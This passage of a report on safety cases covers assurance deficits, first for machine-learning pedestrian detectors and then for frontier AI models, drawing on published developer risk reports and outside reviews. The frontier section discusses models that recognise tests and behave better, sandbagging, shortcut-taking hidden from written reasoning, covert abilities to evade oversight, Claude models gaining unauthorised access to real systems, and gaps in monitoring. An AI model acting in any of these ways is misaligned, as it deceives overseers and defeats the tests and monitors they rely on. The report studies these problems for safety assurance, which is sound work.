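| What remains unknown | People whom neither the camera nor the laser recorded | Obstructions that nobody thought to include | Streets that differ from the trial area |

### Four claims about test evidence

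Engineers at Bosch and York applied the 2011 structure to a pedestrian detector eight years after it appeared. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, state the safety claim as a contract, like those for the autonomous ferry. Where the assumptions hold, the network must meet its guarantees with a probability above a target. The evidence is a measurement on a sample of inputs, such as the share of tests passed. The argument therefore depends on this inference:

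measurement on the sample > threshold ⇒ probability of meeting the guarantees > target.

Their argument has six assurance claim points (ACPs). Two concern the rest of the car: whether the assumptions about roads and other components are valid, and whether the performance target is strict enough for the whole system. The others cover the training process, the training data, the test data, and the results obtained from the test data. For the last two, Burton and colleagues work out four claims that engineers should support:

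- The sample can reveal the faults that matter.
- The sample is representative of the inputs the system will meet.
- The measurement is correlated with the performance that the contract requires.
- Engineers can extrapolate from the sample to all inputs, even where the causes of failure are unknown.

All four are about appropriateness, so a team could support them all and never ask whether the labels were correct.

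Burton and colleagues then tested the first claim. They trained a network on CityPersons, a public collection of street photographs, and looked for parts of the network that responded mainly to the lower half of a person's body. On 383 images from Munich, ten such parts responded to the lower body in 80% to 85% of cases. When they masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian, the figure fell to between 5% and 25%. They conclude that the network had learned to rely on particular body parts, which counts of hits and misses would not have shown.

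This is good evidence that the network has features for legs, but weaker evidence of a fault. The researchers picked those ten parts because they responded to lower bodies, so the drop is unsurprising. They don't report how many masked pedestrians the network missed, and other parts of the network might have compensated for the drop. The result is most useful as a reason to collect the thousand examples of pedestrians with hidden legs.

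Burton and colleagues also assess a mathematical technique that searches for small changes to an image that would fool the network. Within the region it searches, the technique can rule out such failures completely. But engineers have to choose the starting images, and the link between this kind of robustness and the detection rate on real roads is unclear. The paper concludes that existing ways of measuring performance have "only limited value" for a safety case, and that engineers need to combine them.

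### AMLAS

The York guidance, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), turns this kind of reasoning into a six-stage procedure. Each stage has its own argument pattern, and engineers carry out the stages alongside development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent full account.

| Stage | What engineers show for the pedestrian detector | Where it belongs |
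|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the car's safety requirements the detector has to meet | Main argument |
| 2. Requirements | The measurable requirements capture what those mean | Main argument |
| 3. Data | The images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Confidence argument |
| 4. Learning | The type of network, its settings and the training process are suitable | Confidence argument |
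| 5. Verification | The network meets each requirement on images its developers have never seen | Main argument |
| 6. Deployment | It still does so on the car's own computer, and someone will notice if that changes | Main argument |

The arguments from stages 3 and 4 join the main argument at two ACPs, one on the data and one on the trained network. Paterson and colleagues add that the documents cited in stage 1, such as the description of the operating environment, may also need confidence arguments, but they omit those arguments from the diagram for clarity.

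Stage 5 doesn't follow the 2011 admission rule. The main argument in its pattern includes claims that aren't about the detector, such as that "the test data used is sufficient" and that verification was independent of development. The advantage is that nobody can overlook them. But stage 3 also covers the test images, so the doubt about hidden legs could be recorded in either stage. Engineers should record it in one and refer to it from the other, because if they record it in both, they may correct only one.

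Independent verification is more important for machine-learning components than for ordinary software. If developers see that the detector missed a particular child in a red coat, they can add that image to the training data and get a network that finds that child but still misses others. AMLAS therefore requires a separate team to collect the verification images, look for realistic ways to make the network fail, and keep the images from the developers.

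Paterson and colleagues' example, a detector for stop signs, shows how hard stage 2 is. They first require the detector to find the sign in 95% of images within 80 metres, to report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of images, and to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They then replace all three requirements with a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. A detector could keep that score while placing signs less accurately and reporting fewer false ones. Paterson and colleagues recognise that engineers must show that the threshold satisfies all three requirements, but their example doesn't show this, which would be an assurance deficit in the metric.

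### Published applications

The fullest independent test of AMLAS is a safety case for an emergency braking system. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, which detects pedestrians in a simulator and brakes for them, and published its complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They deliberately kept the operating conditions minimal, but the case was still large, with the 34 items of evidence that AMLAS calls for. They found that their simulated images covered an especially limited range of objects other than pedestrians. A simulator contains only the objects that somebody put into it, so a detector could pass every test and then brake for an unfamiliar object, such as a statue. Others can inspect and reuse the published case, but its claim that SMIRK is safe applies only to the simulator.

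A York team applied the learning stage to software that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can harm patients. The original software recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made large changes in 3% of the same cases. The team added a training penalty for large changes, and the software's rate fell to 8%. This is a good example of responding to a problem by changing the design, though 8% is still well over twice the clinicians' rate.

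Other teams have used AMLAS for a satellite that detects wildfires and for software that helps diagnose prostate cancer. The prostate software is already in clinical use, where people discovered a hazard the designers had missed. The software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Engineers had to reopen the hazard analysis, which supplies the requirements for stage 1.

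At a conference in April 2026, Rajiv Murali of the defence company Thales presented *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, which covers work on aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS. The assurance demands become stricter as people supervise the system less closely.

These applications show that engineers in several industries can follow the procedure, but not that it leads to safer systems or that the separate arguments about data and learning help reviewers. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS in its review of earlier methods for concentrating on development. Stage 6 includes monitoring in service, but Paterson and colleagues list the design of such monitoring as an open question, along with how to set precise metrics and how to justify the data requirements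 from a safety perspective.

### The detector within the whole car

Whether a 97% pedestrian detection rate is safe enough depends on the rest of the car. It may be more than enough if a radar can also trigger the brakes independently, but missing three pedestrians in every hundred would be intolerable if the camera is the only sensor. AMLAS takes the car's safety requirements as given, so a separate argument has to justify them.

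*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places the AMLAS argument for the detector within a larger "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) safety case. At the top is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system, who bears the risk and whether that distribution is fair. Below it is a safety argument for the whole system, which for the car would cover the brakes, the other sensors and the driver. The AMLAS argument supports this system argument, and a parallel module covers general-purpose models.

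The system argument has its own ACPs. One is on the list of hazardous scenarios, and its confidence argument explains how engineers generated, reviewed and updated the list. Another confidence argument must justify the safety requirements. For the wildfire satellite, these included finding 95% of the active fires in its images and locating each one to within 200 metres. Tests showing that the satellite met these requirements would be of little use if firefighters needed to know the location to within 50 metres.

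Habli and colleagues also show that a single accuracy figure can mislead. They compare several image classifiers as haze increasingly obscures the pictures, and find that the best classifier in clear conditions doesn't remain the best throughout. An engineer who chose a pedestrian detector by its score on clear days might therefore choose the wrong one for fog. Decisions about how much fog the car must cope with, and whether it should switch to another detector or refuse to drive, belong in the system argument.

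The layers can still share a weakness. Engineers use the description of the operating environment to list hazards, set the detector's requirements, choose its images and plan the monitoring. If the description omits electric scooters, all four could be wrong in the same way and still agree with each other. The pump's description of patients raised the same problem. This is a reason to give the environment description its own confidence argument, even if the AMLAS drawings leave it out.

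### What vehicle standards ask about the remaining uncertainty

For cars, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken camera or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a fault, as when a working detector fails to recognise a person. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components and builds on the other two.

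Under ISO 21448, engineers look for "triggering conditions", circumstances that expose a weakness in the system, and test the system against the known ones. They then explore situations nobody has identified as hazardous and estimate how likely the car is to meet an unknown triggering condition, which is much harder than counting the known ones. As Borg and colleagues describe, they record the remaining risk as acceptable if it is small enough, and otherwise change the system. The standard thus requires a judgement about the kind of gap that the 2011 proposal calls an assurance deficit.

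ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use to argue for "the absence of unreasonable risk". It gives principles for an assurance argument specific to each project and sets no general pass mark. According to a passage quoted in slides by Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would ensure an acceptably low remaining risk. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies these principles to an object detector. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), weaknesses found in operation are among the recommended sources of requirements, so engineers have to keep revising the requirements.

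This is a sensible approach to a new technology, but it gives a manufacturer little help in deciding how much uncertainty is too much. ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as an error rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that the existing standards don't provide that translation for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A company could then defend its 97% carefully without being able to explain why that was the right figure.

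### Deficits that engineers can record but not reduce

The two-part structure helps separate a strong result from a doubtful inference. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DNV of a tool that looks for cracks in photographs. Tests clearly showed that it found cracks as well as experts who examined the same photographs. But the claim was that it matched experts who inspect a structure in person, and they might see cracks that no photograph shows. Under Hafver and colleagues' rule, a claim is "uncertain" whenever the justification for a step is not known to be true, however good the evidence below it, so testing on more photographs would not help. An ACP on the inference would record this doubt separately from the test results.

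The structure also helps when developers retrain the detector, which they may do often. They need a new test report and a new argument about training, but they can keep the argument about the labels if the test images are the same. If everything were in a single argument, they would have to search it for the affected claims.

Other deficits remain however carefully engineers describe them, including one that comes from the number of combinations of conditions a system can face. The 2021 guidance considers a system that must recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction. These four factors, far fewer than vary on real streets, make 16,856 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of signs in each combination, engineers would need about 300 test images per combination with no misses,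 or more than five million images in total.

Conditions that nobody listed are harder still. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, divide the argument according to whether the assumptions about the environment hold. Suppose they hold for 95% of the pedestrians a car meets, and the detector finds 98.3% of those. If it finds an unknown share *q* of the others, its overall rate is

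0.95 × 98.3% + 0.05 × *q*,

which could be anything from 93.4% to 98.4%. More tests under the listed conditions would not narrow this range. Even if the detector were perfect under those conditions, the lower limit would rise only to 95%.

Herd, Zacchi and Burton respond with a claim that the system will detect when its assumptions fail and switch the function off. A sensor can detect heavy rain. Detecting an unfamiliar kind of obstruction is much harder, because on the road the car has no correct answer to compare with the detector's output. If the detector misses the obstruction, a monitor that uses only the same camera images may miss it too. Radar gives the car a second source of information, so engineers who can't reduce the assurance deficit in the detector can at least make the car depend less on the detector.

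## Assurance deficits in safety cases for frontier AI models

AMLAS starts from the safety requirements for a specific task, such as detecting pedestrians. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no single task. A bank may use a model to write software while the model's developer uses it to help train its successor. The developer can't test every use, and it has no accident records for the worst harms it worries about because they have never happened.

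### What developers publish

In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) assessed whether misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4 (roughly, actions its developers would object to) could lead to a catastrophe. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the work took six months and required information from hundreds of people. The resulting 60 pages cover nine representative ways a catastrophe could happen.

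Anthropic has committed to publishing such a report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on outside review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of the reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its own pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control.

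Anthropic's reports contain both safety claims and confidence claims, though they don't separate them into two arguments. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, claims that the model has no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, which would go in a safety argument. It also claims that there is little risk from contamination or "Goodhart's Law" in the tests behind that conclusion, which would go in a confidence argument. Contamination means that test material has leaked into the training data. Goodhart's Law is the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people aim at it, as when developers adjust a model until it passes a particular test.

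The same report claims that Opus 4.6 could not undermine the assessment. This claim is about the model but matters mainly as a reason to trust the tests, so it has the same double role as the insulin pump's self-checks.

Three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company clarified that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system. The monitoring was no weaker than before, but readers now knew about a gap in the testing. Anyone writing a confidence argument for that evidence would have had to state which components the testers had attacked.

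### The eight claims of August 2026

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more systematic. Its section on misalignment mostly concerns two models, Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2, and has eight main claims.

| Claim | Where it would go in a two-part structure |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Safety argument, though it mainly gives a reason to trust other evidence |
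| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Safety argument |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Safety argument |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Safety argument |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safety argument |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it from unknown pervasive misalignment | Safety argument |
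| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Confidence argument |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Safety argument |

"Pervasive" misalignment affects a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. "Context-dependent" misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary, sets out how the claims fit together. Anthropic adds up the risk from known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment, and breaks each of these down as

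probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Claim 7 is equivalent to claiming that a hazard list is complete. The list has eight pathways to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. Mowshowitz rejects the claim because Anthropic already had these eight in mind when it prepared its defences. Success against them is therefore poor evidence about a ninth that nobody expected, much as a pedestrian detector's accuracy on its training images is poor evidence of its accuracy on new ones.

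Claim 3 rests on four lines of support: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the details of how Anthropic trained these models, and the alignment assessment (its tests and reviews of their behaviour). Anthropic describes severe pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line alone, and as "very unlikely" overall. The stronger overall judgement could be justified if the four lines were independent. But if the models could hide misbehaviour well, both the record of earlier models and the alignment assessment might look good because the misbehaviour went undetected.

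The section also lists limitations that are assurance deficits, though it does not call them that. The company acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that capabilities may change suddenly with scale, that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

Overall, Anthropic responded to uncertainty by changing the rating. By Mowshowitz's account, the claims led to a risk of "very low", which the company raised to "low" out of caution. When it later released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explained that the change reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether the models have become more dangerous, which calls for better safeguards, or the company has become less sure, which calls for more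 investigation. Mowshowitz also notes that the rating didn't depend on caution, because Claim 8 already puts one part of the risk at "low" and the total can't be lower than one of its parts.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike an industrial press, a frontier model might pick up clues that it is being tested, such as an implausibly tidy set of files, and behave better than it would elsewhere.

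Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model would sabotage safety research if it had the opportunity. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The tests would expose 90% of such models if the models couldn't tell that they were in a test. If the new model passes, the chance that it is a saboteur falls to

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

Now suppose there is an 80% chance that a saboteur would recognise the tests and behave well throughout. The tests would then expose only 0.2 × 90%, or 18%, of saboteurs, and a pass would leave the chance that the model is a saboteur at about 4%. Running more tests of the same kind would hardly help, because a model that recognised the first hundred would probably recognise the next hundred.

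Developers can measure how often their current models appear to recognise tests, but a low rate among well-behaved models is weak evidence about a badly behaved one. Mowshowitz argues that recognition undermines the tests much more if the model is dangerously misaligned, since such a model has a reason to act on what it notices.

Bad behaviour in a test can also mislead engineers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Neither reckless behaviour in a declared simulation nor good behaviour in a suspicious-looking test shows what a model would do outside the test. To interpret either result, engineers need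 to know whether the model took its surroundings to be real or simulated.

### Abilities that tests fail to draw out

Many safety arguments about frontier models are "inability" arguments, which conclude that a model can't do something harmful. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has that ability, but a failed attempt may be due to a poor prompt, a missing tool or too little time. The model may also be "sandbagging", or deliberately doing worse than it could.

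Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks with a two-hour limit, then solves 25 when another team gives it better tools and a full day. The second result shows that the first understated the model's ability, but 25 may not be the maximum. The assurance deficit is the uncertainty about what a criminal group could achieve with the model over several months. Testers can reduce it by using at least the resources such a group would have, and should reassess it whenever better tools appear.

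Tests can also be too easy. If a model solves nearly every task, a stronger model can't score much higher, so the test stops measuring progress. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a passage about Model 2 in which Anthropic says it is "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements. This confidence claim is useful because it specifies which evidence has lost its value.

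### Training that spoils the evidence

Frontier models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. This reasoning is useful evidence only while the model writes down what it is doing, and training can change whether it does.

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and a penalty meant for the model's actions also affects its written reasoning. In this invented example, the model takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks before the penalty and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. Afterwards it takes 60 and mentions 30. The total has fallen by 40%, but mentioned shortcuts have fallen by two-thirds, so counting only those would overstate the improvement. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would also now miss half of the shortcuts instead of one in ten.

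This deficit is unusual because the developer created it while trying to improve the model. If engineers later cite clean-looking reasoning as evidence, they have to state in the confidence argument whether that reasoning was ever penalized or rewarded. The developer can measure the damage only if it has another way of detecting shortcuts, because otherwise it would see only the fall from 90 to 30.

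The doubt applies to real models. Among the disclosures in Anthropic's August report, Mowshowitz lists exposing reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

### Gaps in monitoring

Developers also cite monitoring of real use. But Anthropic discovered the first three of its cybersecurity incidents only when it went back and scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. According to Mowshowitz, events at OpenAI prompted the review. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and Anthropic found them only in August, while gathering material for METR.

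It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is only modest evidence that the scan works, because a scan that caught half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The reviewer and the model under review were also both Claude, so they may share a weakness, which a confidence argument for the scan should address.

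A safeguard may not even be running. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in this filtering from May 2025 to April 2026. The company published its February risk report during that time. Test results for the filters, however good, were no evidence about conversations that never passed through them. Someone who had to defend the claim that the filters covered all conversations might have looked at the contractors' chats much earlier.

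### One step rewritten as an assured safety argument

Claim 1 of the August report is worth rewriting because so much depends on it. "Covert capabilities" are, roughly, a model's abilities to get around oversight without leaving noticeable signs. The table separates what Anthropic supplied from what has been reconstructed.

| Element | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Mythos 5 and Model 2 are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Anthropic |
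| Evidence | The models do badly at reasoning opaquely, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave | Anthropic, as Mowshowitz summarises it |
| ACP1 | A mark on the arrow from the claim to the evidence | Reconstruction |
| Deficit A | The models may have recognised the tests and deliberately done badly | Anthropic names recognition as a limitation; its application here is reconstruction |
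| Deficit B | The testers may not have drawn out the models' full ability | Anthropic says the capabilities may be stronger than it believes; the reason is reconstruction |
| Deficit C | Capabilities may change suddenly with scale | Anthropic |
| Deficit D | Grading may have taught the models to leave things out of their reasoning | Anthropic disclosed the grading; its application here is reconstruction |
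| First ground for acceptance | Further investigation would probably not reveal strong covert capabilities | Reconstruction |
| Second ground for acceptance | The safety argument would survive if they existed | Reconstruction; Anthropic's own statements count against it |

The second ground fails. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic says many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. For example, observing no sabotage gives the company little reassurance if the models could have hidden it. In the notation used earlier for the pump, *s* is close to 100%, so nearly everything depends on *p*, the probability that the bad news exists. Engineers therefore need a strong case on the first ground for each deficit.

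For deficit A, they could train a model to have an ability and hide it, then check whether the same tests reveal it. Anthropic's experiments with deliberately misaligned models might supply part of this evidence, although Anthropic cites them for Claim 3. For deficit B, an independent team could try to get better results from the same models with more time and better tools.

Deficit C is easier to accept because the testers examined the two models that the claim is about. It matters for the next model, so the register should say that someone must reopen the deficit before relying on the claim for a larger model. For deficit D, engineers could set tasks where they can detect shortcuts without reading the model's reasoning, then count how many of those shortcuts appear in the reasoning.

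Until someone has done this work, the decision field should list A, B and D as open. Raising the overall rating from "very low" to "low" acknowledges that doubts exist, but it doesn't explain why any of the three is tolerable.

An outside review could support the first ground, depending on what the reviewers saw. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. A review like this can test the reasoning, but the reviewers had no raw test results to check for counter-evidence.

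Other METR reviews show the value of judging a conclusion separately from the argument for it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, which is a finding about the argument rather than the size of the risk. METR had access to extensive non-public data when it reviewed the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

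### A number for a cyber-misuse case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to express confidence in a safety argument as a probability. They used Assurance 2.0 and a published template for an inability argument. The argument's top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two claims support it: that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

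Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in the top claim to confidence in a weather forecaster with a track record. If it rains on one in 20 of the days a forecaster said would be sunny, people can be 95% confident in the forecaster's next prediction of sun. Frontier developers have no such record, so Barrett and colleagues needed another source of estimates for the claims at the bottom of the argument.

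In the Delphi method, experts make estimates, consider one another's reasoning and revise. One adaptation uses language models for all the experts. Other people can rerun the exercise and read the reasoning behind each estimate, which is harder with human experts. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong. Models trained on much the same text could agree on the same wrong number every time, and nobody can yet check their estimates against a record of which frontier safety cases turned out to be right.

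Barrett and colleagues then combined estimates for a small, seven-component fragment of the case in two ways. The product method multiplies the seven confidences together. The sum of doubts adds up the seven doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. With either method, confidence in each component needs to be about 99.3% for overall confidence to reach 95%. The other rows of the table apply the same formulas to lower figures.

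| Confidence in each of the seven components | Overall, by product | Overall, by sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

The requirement is so high because all seven claims must be true, so each one is another chance for the argument to fail. An argument with 70 such claims would need about 99.93% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach even 99.3% for claims that involve predictions, such as what attackers will do with a model.

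The effect of a shared doubt depends on the structure of the argument. The product method assumes that the doubts are independent, while the sum of doubts allows for the worst case, in which they never overlap. If all seven claims were doubtful for a single reason, such as a 5% chance that the model had deceived its testers, overall confidence would be 95% rather than 65% or 70%. Barrett and colleagues also suggest supporting a claim with several different arguments. Two independent arguments that each have a 90% chance of being sound would leave a 1% chance that both fail. A shared doubt would raise that chance, because a model that recognised when it was being tested could make both fail at once.

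Developers could also make a weaker claim, for instance that the probability of damage above a certain amount is no more than a stated percentage, and they might then have more confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues conclude that quantifying confidence is difficult but that trying to do so can improve the safety case. They recommend that outsiders search for flaws, and they rank doubts by their effect on overall confidence, their effect on the logic, how likely they are to prove justified, and the effort needed to resolve them.

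In 2025, it seemed that an inability argument might be adequate for the models of the time. The strongest models are now too capable for that argument to work for cyber misuse. Claude models have broken into real systems, and in August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. A developer that can't make an inability argument has to argue that its safeguards will hold, so evidence about monitoring and filters becomes much more important.

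### What safety engineers find missing

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compared AI developers' safety plans with the engineering of systems such as aircraft flight controls. They described eight steps, from defining the environment to writing the assurance case, and regarded three as the most important and most likely to go wrong: analysing hazards, checking that the safety requirements deal with those hazards, and making the overall case. They also criticised developers for drawing the system boundary too narrowly, around the model and not the people and organisations that use it.

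When engineers can't be sure of a component, they normally add another to compensate, such as a "guard" that checks the first component's behaviour while it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of this practice in the company and national frameworks they examined. Developers relied on weak methods such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and fixed problems by adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby said "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

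Part of this criticism is now out of date, because Anthropic's August report includes a list of pathways to harm, a claim that the list is sufficient, and an appendix on monitoring and on measures that block dangerous actions. The complaint about boundaries still applies. According to Mowshowitz, the section on misalignment excludes honest mistakes and careless code. He objects that most of the harm in a recent series of failures at OpenAI, including damage to a training pipeline, was incidental, and that none of it required a model with a grand plan.

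Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that, in most proposals for frontier safety cases, a model counts as safe to deploy because its developer tested it and couldn't find a problem. The safety argument for an airliner includes test flights, but also the careful decisions engineers made throughout its development. They want evidence from the whole life of a model, including choices about its design and training. For example, developers determine during training whether a penalty can affect the model's written reasoning, and a safety case that began with the finished model could easily omit this.

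They also find that the template Barrett and colleagues used is missing a step. The claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. An engineer could be 99.3% confident in the test results and still not know whether they establish the claim.

AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues warn that this history gives no reason to trust AI developers' safety cases if the developers adopt the name but not the methods.

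### Why developers use a looser form

Safety cases for frontier models are loose partly because of the models themselves. Bowman reports that the traditional approach proved inadequate for today's models. It relies on capability (the model couldn't cause a catastrophe), alignment (it wouldn't try) and control (its developers would stop it). Without monitoring, current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things", so a safety case can't rest on inability alone. Developers therefore combine partial support from several sources. This is reasonable, but the combined argument depends on how independent the sources are, so it needs a confidence argument more than a simple argument does.

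Safety cases also face an objection in principle. Greenblatt, a critic cited by Feakins and colleagues, thinks that writing them has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about cases written to show that an aircraft was safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

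Time is also a constraint. The August report is 186 pages long, and the company has promised a new one at least every six months. Nobody could write hundreds of confidence claims on that schedule, but a register of the dozen most important deficits, with a reason for accepting each, would add only a few pages. Under ACARP, most of the effort would go to claims like Claim 1, on which many others depend.

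Finally, developers can't publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A public confidence argument, for example, might have to describe exactly where the monitoring is weak. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders could examine such evidence and publish their conclusions. When METR reviewed the section on automated research, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what was removed. Under a similar agreement, reviewers could read a confidential register of deficits and tell the public how many they considered unjustified.
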